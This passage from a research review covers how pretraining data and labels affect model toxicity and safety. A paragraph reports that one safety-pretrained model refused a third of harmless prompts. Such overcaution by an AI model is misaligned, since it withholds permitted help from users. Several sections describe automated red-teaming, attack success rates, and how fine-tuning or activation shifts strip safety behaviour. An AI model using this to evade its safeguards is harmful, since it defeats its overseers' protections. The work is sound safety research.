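| Reward-weighted regression | slightly below plain imitation | 58.2 |

Conditional training cut the average score by 92%. With 4,096 passages per model, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.002, so sampling error can't explain the drop, although there seems to have been only one pretraining run per objective. Scores for the most toxic passages fell by about as much as the average. The scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have lowered them further.

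The two methods that reduced toxicity most never penalize the model. They only change which text it imitates or what precedes that text. These results don't show that rewards are ineffective, because the reward-based methods were weak versions of the idea. In the toxicity runs, $\beta$ was 1 and $R$ lay between −1 and 0, so reward-weighted regression still trained the model to imitate even the most toxic sentence possible, with $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the weight of a perfectly clean one. Neither reward-based method scored text that the model itself had written, whereas RLHF does so throughout training.

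The grading was circular because Detoxify both labelled the text and scored the results. Korbak and colleagues report no scores from a second classifier and no human ratings of these passages. The 92% is therefore an upper estimate of the real improvement, and we can't tell how much too high it is.

The thresholds were also extremely strict. The paper lists 0.00056 for conditional training, presumably on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1, so a sentence scoring 0.001 counted as bad. The "good" label therefore seems to have meant that text was about as harmless as text gets, rather than just not abusive. For unlikelihood training the threshold was 0.00078, and the penalty applied to every token of a bad sentence, including words like "the". This may be why that model had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word.

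Conditional training did slightly better than plain imitation on LAMBADA, while the other four methods did worse. Its GLUE average was within the margin of error of plain imitation's. As a rough check on general ability, the team also sampled passages from GPT-3 and measured how far each small model's probabilities diverged from GPT-3's. Of the five methods, conditional training produced the smallest divergence. Text generated after conditional training had a somewhat less varied vocabulary than text generated after plain imitation, but none of the methods made the text collapse into repetition.

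Filtering came close to conditional training on both toxicity and GLUE, so the labels may matter less than the table suggests. The filter judged whole documents by their average score, so a long, polite document with one vicious sentence could stay in, whereas conditional training labelled that sentence individually. A filter that removed single sentences might have narrowed the gap, but Korbak and colleagues didn't try one.

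### Ten rounds of hostile prompts

Text written without a prompt is the easy case. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple formula for why hostile prompts are harder, and why a label might help. Suppose every text comes from some source $f$, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. If $h$ is the text so far and $w$ a possible next token, a model without labels has to average over its guesses about the source:

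$$\Pr(w \mid h) = \sum_f \Pr(f \mid h)\,\Pr(w \mid f, h).$$

A few abusive sentences in the prompt raise the probability of an abusive source, so whoever writes the prompt also sets the tone of the answer. A model that receives $f$ as an input does not have to infer it from the prompt.

Korbak and colleagues tested this by red-teaming each model with an automated search for prompts that produce toxic text. They began with a pool of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In each round they scored every new prompt by the average toxicity of 512 continuations, then picked four prompts, favouring the highest-scoring ones, and had InstructGPT write 20 more like them. They ran ten searches per model, each lasting ten rounds.

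After ten rounds, the conditional model's average score was still lower than the plain model's by up to a factor of ten. The most effective prompts against the plain model were strings of obscenities, and its continuations had an average score of 0.96. Half-finished insults such as "You're so stupid, you" worked best against the conditional model, with an average score of 0.16. If most continuations score close to 0 or 1, that is about one toxic continuation in six.

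But the scores for all the methods kept rising from round to round, with no clear plateau by the tenth. The factor of ten applies to an adversary who stops after ten rounds, and one who continued would have found worse prompts.

Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity, both in the search and on a fixed set of hard prompts. The best prompt the search found against it was the single letter "B", with an average score of 0.008. Some of this robustness may come from damage to the model, which did poorly on LAMBADA. But the result is consistent with what Coalson and colleagues found with IF-Guide, which also lowers the probability of toxic tokens. Explicit penalties seem to make models more robust to attack than changing what they imitate does.

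The conditional model's weakness may be partly due to the label's position. In the red-teaming test, the label "good" came first, followed by the hostile prompt and then the model's continuation. In training, sentences labelled "good" never contained abuse, because abusive sentences got the other label. The training text therefore had no examples of what should follow "good" and an insult, a gap that filtering also leaves.

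Unlike filtering, conditional training offers a way around the gap. When a user sends a complete insult, a developer could insert the "good" label between it and the model's reply. People on the web sometimes answer abuse politely, so the labelled corpus should contain many examples of this pattern for the model to learn from. Korbak and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

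Developers usually pretrain on unlabelled text and use feedback afterwards. To compare this with using feedback from the start, Korbak and colleagues took their plain model after 50% and after 90% of its pretraining data, then continued training on the remaining 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens with each of the five feedback objectives. Every model was trained on the same amount of text in total.

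None of the fine-tuned models reached the low toxicity of the model trained with labels from the start, and the gap was wider for those that switched at 90%. A parallel experiment on leaking personal information, such as addresses and phone numbers, showed the same pattern. Conditional pretraining averaged 0.0013 leaks per character, compared with 0.0018 and 0.0023 for the two fine-tuned models. The model with labels from the start was also more robust to red-teaming in both experiments.

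These results suggest, as Korbak and colleagues conclude, that it is better for a model never to learn undesirable behaviour than to unlearn it. Two features of the design weaken that reading. The fine-tuned models saw far fewer labels, so the amount of feedback could matter more than its timing, and the researchers say that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. Adding two unfamiliar tokens to a partly trained model also made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens, which was a third of the remaining training for the model that switched at 90%.

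However, even 300 million tokens was generous for fine-tuning. It was roughly 10% of the training data, whereas Korbak and colleagues cite instruction-tuning projects that used between 0.2% and 1.6% of their budget for fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning in this experiment used existing web text with scores attached, as all five objectives do, rather than RLHF. Korbak and colleagues say in a footnote that they also tried reinforcement learning with KL penalties, the kind that RLHF uses, but left those runs out because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. **The paper therefore reports no comparison between conditional training and RLHF.** Its abstract says that pretraining with feedback works much better than ordinary pretraining "followed by finetuning with feedback", which a reader could easily take to include RLHF.

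The footnote is weak evidence in favour of imitation. Korbak had already published research on reinforcement learning with KL penalties, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the poor results. But without the scores, the settings or the number of attempts, nobody else can tell whether reinforcement learning failed for a general reason or one specific to these experiments.

One plausible reason, specific to this experiment, is that the plain model seldom wrote toxic text. Its unprompted text had an average toxicity of 0.0141, so if toxic passages score close to 1, only about one passage in 70 was toxic. Reinforcement learning can only discourage what the model writes during training, so it would have had few toxic passages to discourage. Training on hostile prompts would have supplied many more. InstructGPT is also a very different system from the one in the footnote, with 1,000 times as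 many parameters and a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

### Labels in plain words

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested labels at a much larger scale in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. Their models had 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters, and the longer training runs covered about 300 billion tokens, roughly 90 times as many as Korbak and colleagues used. They split their corpus, mostly web pages, into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective. About 4% of the samples scored 0.5 or higher.

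Neither method added new tokens to the vocabulary. One put "toxicity: 0.5" in front of samples that scored at least 0.5, and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of those below 0.1. The other used an instruction, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both methods left everything between the two thresholds unlabelled, along with a random share of the rest, so that the model would also learn to handle text without labels. The instruction method left about 65% of the samples unlabelled.

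For comparison, the team trained a model on filtered text, in which clean samples replaced every sample that scored 0.5 or higher. They then tested each model on all of RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the toxicity probability over 25 attempts for the longer training runs.

| Parameters | Unlabelled text | Filtered text | Instructions, none in prompt | Instructions, non-toxic one in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
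| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The instructions worked at every model size, and best at the largest. If every prompt carried the same risk, the largest model's result would correspond to a drop in toxic continuations from 1.7% to 0.5%. Labels with two fixed numerical values did almost as well, with toxicity probabilities of 0.17 and 0.16 for the two smaller models. Exact scores such as 0.67 did much worse.

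Almost all of the improvement depended on including the instruction in the prompt. Without it, the labelled models were only a little less toxic than the model trained on unlabelled text. Conditional training lets the prompt control toxicity, but the model can still produce toxic text. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the opposite instruction to get toxic text on purpose.

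The filter in this comparison was mild. When the team lowered its threshold to about 0.35 for the smallest model, in a shorter training run, toxicity probability fell to 0.23, compared with 0.15 for instructions. Welbl and colleagues filtered far more strictly. Their strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents and lowered toxicity probability by 58%, from about 0.53 to 0.22, when the results are weighted by the numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts in the full benchmark. Instructions lowered it by between 60% and 70% without discarding any documents. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and probably different versions of Perspective, but it suggests that labels can at least match strict filtering.

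The labelled models lost little ability, staying within about 1.5% of the unlabelled model's average accuracy on five standard language tasks. They were also slightly better on average at recognizing offensive text, as one might hope, since they had seen such text with a description attached.

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared their results with those of Wang and colleagues, who had a language model write a large amount of non-toxic text and then fine-tuned on it. Wang and colleagues used a model with 357 million parameters and the same pretraining data. Their method lowered toxicity probability by 38%, compared with 60% for instructions during pretraining. The result agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that starting early helps, and it comes from a different team using a different classifier and much more data. But Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective both to label the training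 text and to grade the outputs, and relying on one classifier for both is a weakness of Korbak and colleagues' study too. Prabhumoye and colleagues also didn't test an RLHF model, and they reported only the result for all prompts together, which doesn't show how well instructions work when the prompt is already abusive.

### Fewer labels, other labels and larger models

A developer may not need to label much of the corpus. In one variation, Prabhumoye and colleagues added instructions to only about 7.5% of the samples, half of them toxic and half not. In the shorter training run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this lowered toxicity probability by 60%, compared with 63% when they labelled 35% of the samples. The gap was wider in the longer run (51% against 64%), and the extra labels helped the smallest model more.

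Google did something similar with PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023, by adding control tokens for toxicity to part of its pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues cite this as follow-up work with good results. PaLM 2 would be the most important test of the method because it was a commercial system rather than a small research model. But *Dolma* (2024), which reviews how developers prepare pretraining data, points out that Google gave too little detail about either the toxicity scoring or the control tokens for others to reproduce them.

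More recent work has used a wider range of labels. For example, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) adds tags for harmful content as one part of a larger programme. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels documents with the website they came from, a kind of label that CTRL also used. Its toxicity test copies the procedure of Korbak and colleagues, using Detoxify to score 4,096 passages. With the address of the English Wikipedia as context, the model trained with these labels had a significantly lower toxicity score than the standard model. The address also lowered the standard model's score, but by less.

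This experiment avoids the circular grading in the other two. Detoxify had no part in choosing the labels, so the model can't have learned from them to exploit Detoxify's errors. Labels can evidently reduce toxicity without a toxicity classifier in training, as long as some sources are more civil than others. The model probably writes encyclopedic text after a Wikipedia address, though, so a developer who wants civil conversation needs a label that marks civility without changing the genre.

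Castillo and colleagues addressed the weakness that hostile prompts exposed. In earlier versions of conditional training, the label is in the same token stream as the prompt, so later text can outweigh the label. They gave the labels a separate network, which the part of the model that writes text can read from but can't change. They also replaced the good and bad labels with 844 features of meaning, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, many of them repeats.

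The test measured whether an attacker could make the model stop writing about a concept specified by its labels. The model kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept when attacked with automatically written prompts. Two instruction-tuned models of similar size, given the concept as an ordinary instruction, kept 26% and 19%. A smaller version with 400 million parameters also resisted attack much better than a conventional model trained on the same data. Attackers who could directly alter the model's internal activations still removed much of the effect.

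If toxicity behaves like these concepts, a separate channel for labels would fix much of what red-teaming found. Castillo and colleagues didn't measure toxicity, however. They estimate that labelling enough text with their method for a single pass over the data would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining itself. Labelling text as good or bad with a small classifier takes far less.

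None of these toxicity experiments compares labelled pretraining with RLHF. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats Korbak and colleagues' experiment at a larger scale and includes an RLHF model. Some researchers have instead moved preference training into pretraining. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) cites control tokens as an early success in pretraining for safety, but it uses direct preference optimization (DPO) on text that the model writes during pretraining.

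## Keeping, rewriting or adding harmful text instead of removing it

Developers filter their data on the assumption that the cleanest corpus gives the safest model, and experiments mostly support this for base models that get no further training. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, each stricter filter made the model's responses to toxic prompts less toxic. But developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining. If the removed text would have made later training work better, the cleanest corpus could lead to a worse final model.

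Experiments that add or rewrite hateful text mostly measure toxicity, while those that add refusals, warning tags or safety comments measure how often a model carries out harmful requests.

### Adding 4chan to the corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to pretraining data. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The amount of clean C4 text stayed the same, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each share, with different random seeds.

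Without further treatment, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output, up to a 4chan share of 20%, as the imitation objective predicts. General knowledge hardly changed. When the total number of training tokens was equal, accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. The models also became better at recognizing toxic text as the 4chan share rose, which fits the finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering weakens this ability.

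The team then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it generates text. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict whether a text is toxic from the activations of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). Each probe defines a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. During generation, the team shifted the activations of 30 heads along these directions, away from toxicity.

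They compared steering to SFT on general instruction data, DPO on a public dataset of AI-rated answers, and the two labelling methods of Prabhumoye and colleagues. The table gives Perspective toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from each benchmark. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a method damages the model's general ability to predict language.

| Pretraining text | Further step | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
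|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | SFT | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Clean | weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Labelled with scores | low score in prompt | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Labelled with instructions | non-toxic instruction in prompt | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
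| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | SFT | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan | weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 10% 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after each of these treatments. After steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text. It rose with larger shares but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

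The advantage is much clearer on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts. On ToxiGen, medium steering brought the 4chan model to 8.2, while the clean model scored 19.8 at about the same loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, weak steering of the 4chan model worked about as well as medium steering of the clean model, with less damage. At the next level of strength the two were nearly equal (14.3 at a loss of 2.85, against 13.3 at 2.88). Li, Chen and colleagues trained their main probes on ToxiGen texts. If the steering used those probes, its ToxiGen scores probably overstate its effect.

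After clean pretraining, imitation (SFT) and preference training (DPO) reduced toxicity by about the same small amount. After pretraining with 10% 4chan text, SFT reached 25.8 on RealToxicityPrompts and DPO reached 13.0. Toxic pretraining data therefore helped preference training a lot and imitation only slightly. This may be because DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, so it can use what the model has learned about bad text, while SFT only raises the probability of good answers.

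This is weak evidence about SFT in general, because the instruction data wasn't chosen for civility. But the preference data didn't specifically target toxicity either, and DPO still cut the 4chan model's score by 72%. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO after training on 10% 4chan text also reached a slightly lower score than medium steering, with a much lower loss.

The labelling methods did surprisingly badly on RealToxicityPrompts. An instruction in the prompt lowered the score only from 31.2 to 30.1, although Prabhumoye and colleagues had cut toxicity probability by at least 60% with the same method. The metrics differ, but the corpus may matter too. If the labelled models were trained only on C4, as their place among the clean-data baselines suggests, they saw very few samples labelled toxic, so they could learn little about what the label meant.

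The team also tested an automated attack with 200 harmful requests. It succeeded about 80% of the time against both the clean model and the 10% model. Strong steering lowered this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. With only 200 requests, that gap could be due to chance.

### Why toxic data might make toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues explain their results by how a network stores concepts, or features. Earlier research suggests that a network represents many features as directions in its activation space. A network usually needs more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular, and changing one feature disturbs others. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is

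$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

A value of 0 means that the feature is orthogonal to every other, and a value of 1 means that another feature lies along the same line. If we steer a model by shifting its activations a distance $s$ along $v_i$, the reading of feature $j$ changes by $s\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$. With an entanglement of 0.8, at least one unrelated feature changes by 80% as much as the one we meant to change.

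The team tested how entanglement depends on training data in a tiny transformer, with 12 features and only four dimensions to store them in. For $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}},$$

which is 0.43 here. In practice the average was around 0.8. Features that appeared rarely in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement dropped as the team added examples of them. By analogy, a model that has seen almost no abuse may store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for other things, so any attempt to suppress toxicity damages those as well.

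The evidence from the larger models is less direct because it doesn't measure how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other directions. Probes predicted toxicity slightly better in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, and more of the 4chan model's attention heads had very accurate probes. This shows that toxicity was easier to read from its activations.

Some of the numbers in the table seem to count against the explanation. Strong steering raised the loss of the 10% model by 0.61 and that of the clean model by only 0.28. If the 10% model's toxicity feature were less entangled, the same steering should have raised its loss by less. The same nominal strength may produce a larger shift in the 10% model than in the clean one, which would also explain why its toxicity fell further. The practical result, a better trade-off at some strengths, doesn't depend on whether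 the explanation is right.

### What preference training leaves in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied what DPO changes inside a model and partly motivated adding toxic data. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), Lee, Bai and colleagues found that a direction in the model's final-layer activations corresponds to toxicity. They also found that certain vectors stored in its later layers point the same way and influence whether it writes toxic text.

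DPO left these vectors in place and made small changes across the network that kept the activations away from the regions that trigger toxic output. The mechanism that produces toxic text still worked. Li, Chen and colleagues add that a simple linear shift of the fine-tuned model's activations is enough to undo the protection. Coalson and colleagues read next-word predictions layer by layer and similarly found that their DPO model followed the base model until nearly the last layer.

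Supporters of better pretraining data often cite this finding, because a model that never learned to write abuse would need no detour. But the finding doesn't favour imitation over preference training for fine-tuning. SFT also makes limited changes to an existing network, and a model could learn the same kind of detour from polite demonstrations. Li, Chen and colleagues concluded that if later training can't delete the concept of toxicity, the model may be better off with a clear concept that later training can use.

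The more recent *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) instead trains a model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text to try to remove toxic features from its internal activations. The tests included automated attacks and attempts to retrain the model to be toxic again, but they used small models such as GPT-2 and Gemma-2B and no human ratings.

### Rewriting toxic text

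A developer can also rewrite a toxic document in less toxic language while keeping its subject. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a language model rewrote pairs of messages from 100,000 threads on 4chan's politics board. The rewritten messages had lower Perspective toxicity scores than conversations the same model generated from scratch. These scores measure only the data, so testing whether rewriting helps requires training a model on the rewritten text.

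Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, prompted an existing Qwen2.5 model to rewrite each text in a hate speech dataset without the toxicity. Prompting alone left much of the abuse in place, so they also fine-tuned a small model on the original hate speech. At every token, their program compares the two models' predictions and lowers the scores of the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours most. The more the predictions differ, the more tokens the program suppresses and the more strongly it suppresses them.

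The program writes several versions of each text and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,(1 - t(y)) + (1-\lambda)\, s(a, y),$$

where $t(y)$ is the toxicity score that Detoxify gives to version $y$, $s(a,y)$ measures how close its meaning is to that of the original text $a$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

The team fine-tuned four models on the rewritten texts and sampled 25 continuations of each ToxiGen example. Toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL and from 0.59 to 0.16 for Llama-2-7B. The rewritten texts covered hatred based on race, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not disability. GPT2-XL's toxicity probability on prompts about disability still fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

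When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on text with the hateful passages removed, its toxicity hardly changed. The two studies used different classifiers and metrics, so we can't compare the figures directly. But we would expect this contrast if a model needs examples of civil text on subjects that usually attract abuse, because filtering removes many of those examples and rewriting creates new ones.

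There are two reasons to discount the size of the improvement. First, Detoxify both helped select the rewritten texts and scored the models trained on them. Second, the fine-tuned models produced much less varied text. For GPT2-XL, the standard measure of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.46 to 0.22, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that outputs may become more conservative or template-like. A model that repeats a few bland phrases would score well on toxicity even if it had learned nothing about civility. Losses in general knowledge ranged from about 1 percentage point for GPT2-XL to 4 for Falcon-7B.

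How the text was rewritten also made a large difference. The plain request alone lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability only to 0.48, while also suppressing hateful tokens lowered it to 0.26. Then choosing the best of three versions by the formula above raised it slightly, to 0.28, but kept the texts closer to their original meaning. These comparisons sampled at a single level of randomness, whereas the full method, which reached 0.18, used several.

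Shao and colleagues present rewriting as a way to clean pretraining data, but they used it only for fine-tuning. In one small pretraining experiment, deletion worked better than rewriting, though the experiment measured social bias rather than toxicity. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. When a large Llama model rewrote those sentences, the resulting models' bias fell surprisingly little. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance equally but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone doesn't explain the reduction. One suggested explanation for the weak effect of rewriting is that the rewritten sentences carried over the Llama model's biases.

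### Refusals, moral lessons and warning tags

The largest programme of this kind aims at harmful requests. Maini and colleagues pretrained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on web text that they had first scored for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5. They took the higher of two classifiers' scores, so as to miss as little harmful text as possible. They then treated the text in four ways:

- A language model rewrote harmful passages with added context and warnings, for example as a lecture or as a conversation between parent and child. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.
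- It turned the worst passages, with scores of 4 and 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- It rewrote those dialogues as articles about the ethics of such requests.
- The team inserted a special warning token at random places in unsafe passages, at 5% of token positions.

The warning token is related to the "bad" label of Korbak and colleagues, but developers use it differently. While the finished model writes, a program keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely each is to produce the warning token next. It drops the half most likely to produce the token and continues with the best of the rest.

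Before any fine-tuning, the standard base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After SFT on chat data with some refusals, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. To test whether safety pretraining still made a difference, the team fine-tuned the models again on harmless grade-school mathematics and retested them.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics |
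|---|---|
| All text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten passages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens added as well | about 8% |

The model pretrained only on the safest text did worse than the one pretrained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that it never learned how to respond to unsafe material because it had never seen any. But the difference is only five points, and each figure seems to come from a single pretraining run. The later rows are stronger evidence, because each addition gave the model more text about dangerous subjects and lowered the attack success rate.

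The refusals and moral lessons are demonstrations, like the 80 answers that Solaiman and Dennison used, but there are far more of them and they are part of the pretraining data. The model learns from them with the ordinary imitation objective. They show good responses to bad requests, which filtered text lacks. This is encouraging for imitation, but all the models in the comparison went through SFT and none through RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show how the best of them would compare with a model trained on human feedback.

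The drop from 20% to about 8% probably depends partly on the special decoding procedure, which discards risky continuations as the model writes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, describe the warning tokens as much less effective without it. Timing also mattered, since the attack success rate after the mathematics was about 30% when the team introduced the tokens only at the SFT stage.

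SafeLM may also refuse too much. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless questions that sound dangerous. But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of their own models. When they fine-tuned SafeLM's base model on their own SFT data, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, but harmful requests succeeded more often. This suggests that SafeLM's own fine-tuning caused much of its excess caution and some of its resistance to attack.

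The SafeLM results, like O'Brien and colleagues' test of two chat models from the same project, concern harmful requests. They don't contradict Welbl and colleagues' finding that filtering lowers toxicity.

### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same datasets to study timing. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The models trained only on safe text until they switched to a mixture that included the rewritten passages and refusals. They switched at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. One set of models also had the warning tokens. The team measured the models' compliance with harmful requests.

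With ordinary sampling, the base model that never switched was the least safe of the four, and those that switched after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. After SFT, the models that switched partway through also did better than the one that never switched. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, switching at around 20% gave the best results. With the decoding procedure that avoids the warning token, switching at the very start usually worked best, presumably because the model then had all of pretraining to learn what the token meant.

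Starting the interventions early didn't make the models less capable. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks was 37.2% for the model with the interventions from the start and 36.1% for the one without them. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. Sam and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the synthetic text. Models that started the interventions early also refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

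The team acknowledges that timing and quantity are confounded, because a model that switches earlier also sees more rewritten text and more refusals. They argue that more synthetic text didn't consistently make a model safer, since the models that switched at 20% often did better than those that had it from the start. This is a reasonable answer for the three models that switched at some point.

It doesn't help with the fourth. The model that stayed on safe text saw no refusals during pretraining, which alone could explain its poor result. The comparison also lacks a model pretrained on the original, unfiltered text. So the experiment shows that safe text with refusals and rewritten passages is better than safe text alone, but it can't show that removing harmful text makes a model less safe than leaving it in. The only evidence for that claim is the gap between 38.8% and 43.8% in the earlier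 study.

The error bars in the main safety results also seem to come from sampling the same models repeatedly, not from repeating the pretraining. Small differences between switching at 20% and at 60% may therefore not recur if the models were pretrained again.

### Safety comments inside the text

A model trained only on safe documents might still work out something unsafe from them. To test this, Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs and their health effects, some of them dangerous. They treat saying that a certain drug causes heart failure as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but treat naming a drug in answer to a request for something that causes heart failure as harmful.

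The team pretrained small models (135 million parameters) on text about this world, then fine-tuned them to refuse the harmful questions. One model was pretrained without any harmful sentences, but attacks on its prompts still succeeded 30.6% of the time, and harmless fine-tuning raised that to 43.2%. It had learned that the drug causes heart failure and could work back from the effect to the drug. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings led to higher rates, 43% and 62%, perhaps because a warning still names the drug. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

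This problem applies much more to knowledge than to tone, since nobody needs to deduce an insult from medical facts. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter hardly affected general knowledge, so the loss in the artificial world may be partly due to that world's small size.

Li, Tang and colleagues propose safety reflections as a remedy. They divide the pretraining text into segments of about 100 words and insert after each one a classifier's short verdict on whether it was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contained. An unsafe verdict also ends the document, so the model learns to stop there. The verdict comes after the text, unlike the labels of Korbak and colleagues, which come before each sentence, so it teaches the model to judge what it has just read or written. In the artificial world, this lowered the two attack success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on harmless questions.

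They then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text, with verdicts in both the pretraining and the SFT data. These models resisted attacks better than SafeLM and better than a standard model with safety fine-tuning. Adding verdicts only in SFT was less effective. When classifying text, the models with verdicts in both stages caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for those with verdicts only in SFT, but they raised slightly more false alarms.

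The protection depends on who controls the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out two measures used in the main fine-tuning tests. In those tests, the company running the model mixes a few of its own safety examples into the customer's data and makes the model begin every answer with a verdict. Removing both measures raised the attack success rate from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

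Minder and colleagues used longer comments. They wrote a constitution, a list of values that an assistant should hold, and had a language model follow it in writing first-person comments on about 10% of pretraining documents. Half of the commented text was harmful. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, including one on ordinary text and one that learned nothing from the harmful documents. All the models then had the same SFT and none received a reward, so the whole pipeline is imitation.

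The models with comments carried out fewer harmful requests under attack than either the ordinary or the filtered model. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining worked at least as well against attacks as adding them from the start. But on moral dilemmas unlike anything in training, only the comments added from the start helped. At this size, the early-comment model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late-comment one. The gap was only about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but those models were both larger and trained on five times as much text, so we can't say whether model size or the amount of text narrowed the gap.

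The comments had to be personal to have this effect. In smaller test runs, models trained with third-person comments or plain summaries followed the constitution about as well as ordinary models, although they resisted attacks slightly better. Commenting only on harmful documents, or only on harmless ones, also weakened the result. The benefit on moral dilemmas appeared only when the assistant's answers in the SFT data resembled the comments from pretraining.

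Minder and colleagues also found less lasting protection than Maini and colleagues had. After they fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 harmless chemistry examples, direct harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. Comments from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2% for every model, including the one pretrained on ordinary text.

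## Where imitation ends and reward optimization begins

For much of the training text in these experiments, developers used a classifier, Perspective or Detoxify, to decide which documents to filter out, which sentences to label "good", and which rewritten version of a hateful post to include. The models only imitated this text, but by selecting it for its scores, developers may have done some reward optimization before training began. If so, imitation accounts for only part of the reduction in toxicity.

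*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) separates a developer's choice of the distribution a model should ideally have from the choice of method for getting a real network close to it. Filtering, conditional training and RLHF aim for surprisingly similar distributions but use very different methods to reach them.

### What each method aims for

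Suppose that training works perfectly and that every method starts from the same base model, which gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. (Real RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had SFT, so imitation has done some of the work by then.)

A filter that judges replies keeps those with a toxicity score $s(y)$ of at most $\tau$:

$$\pi_{\text{filter}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[s(y) \le \tau]}{Z(x)}.$$

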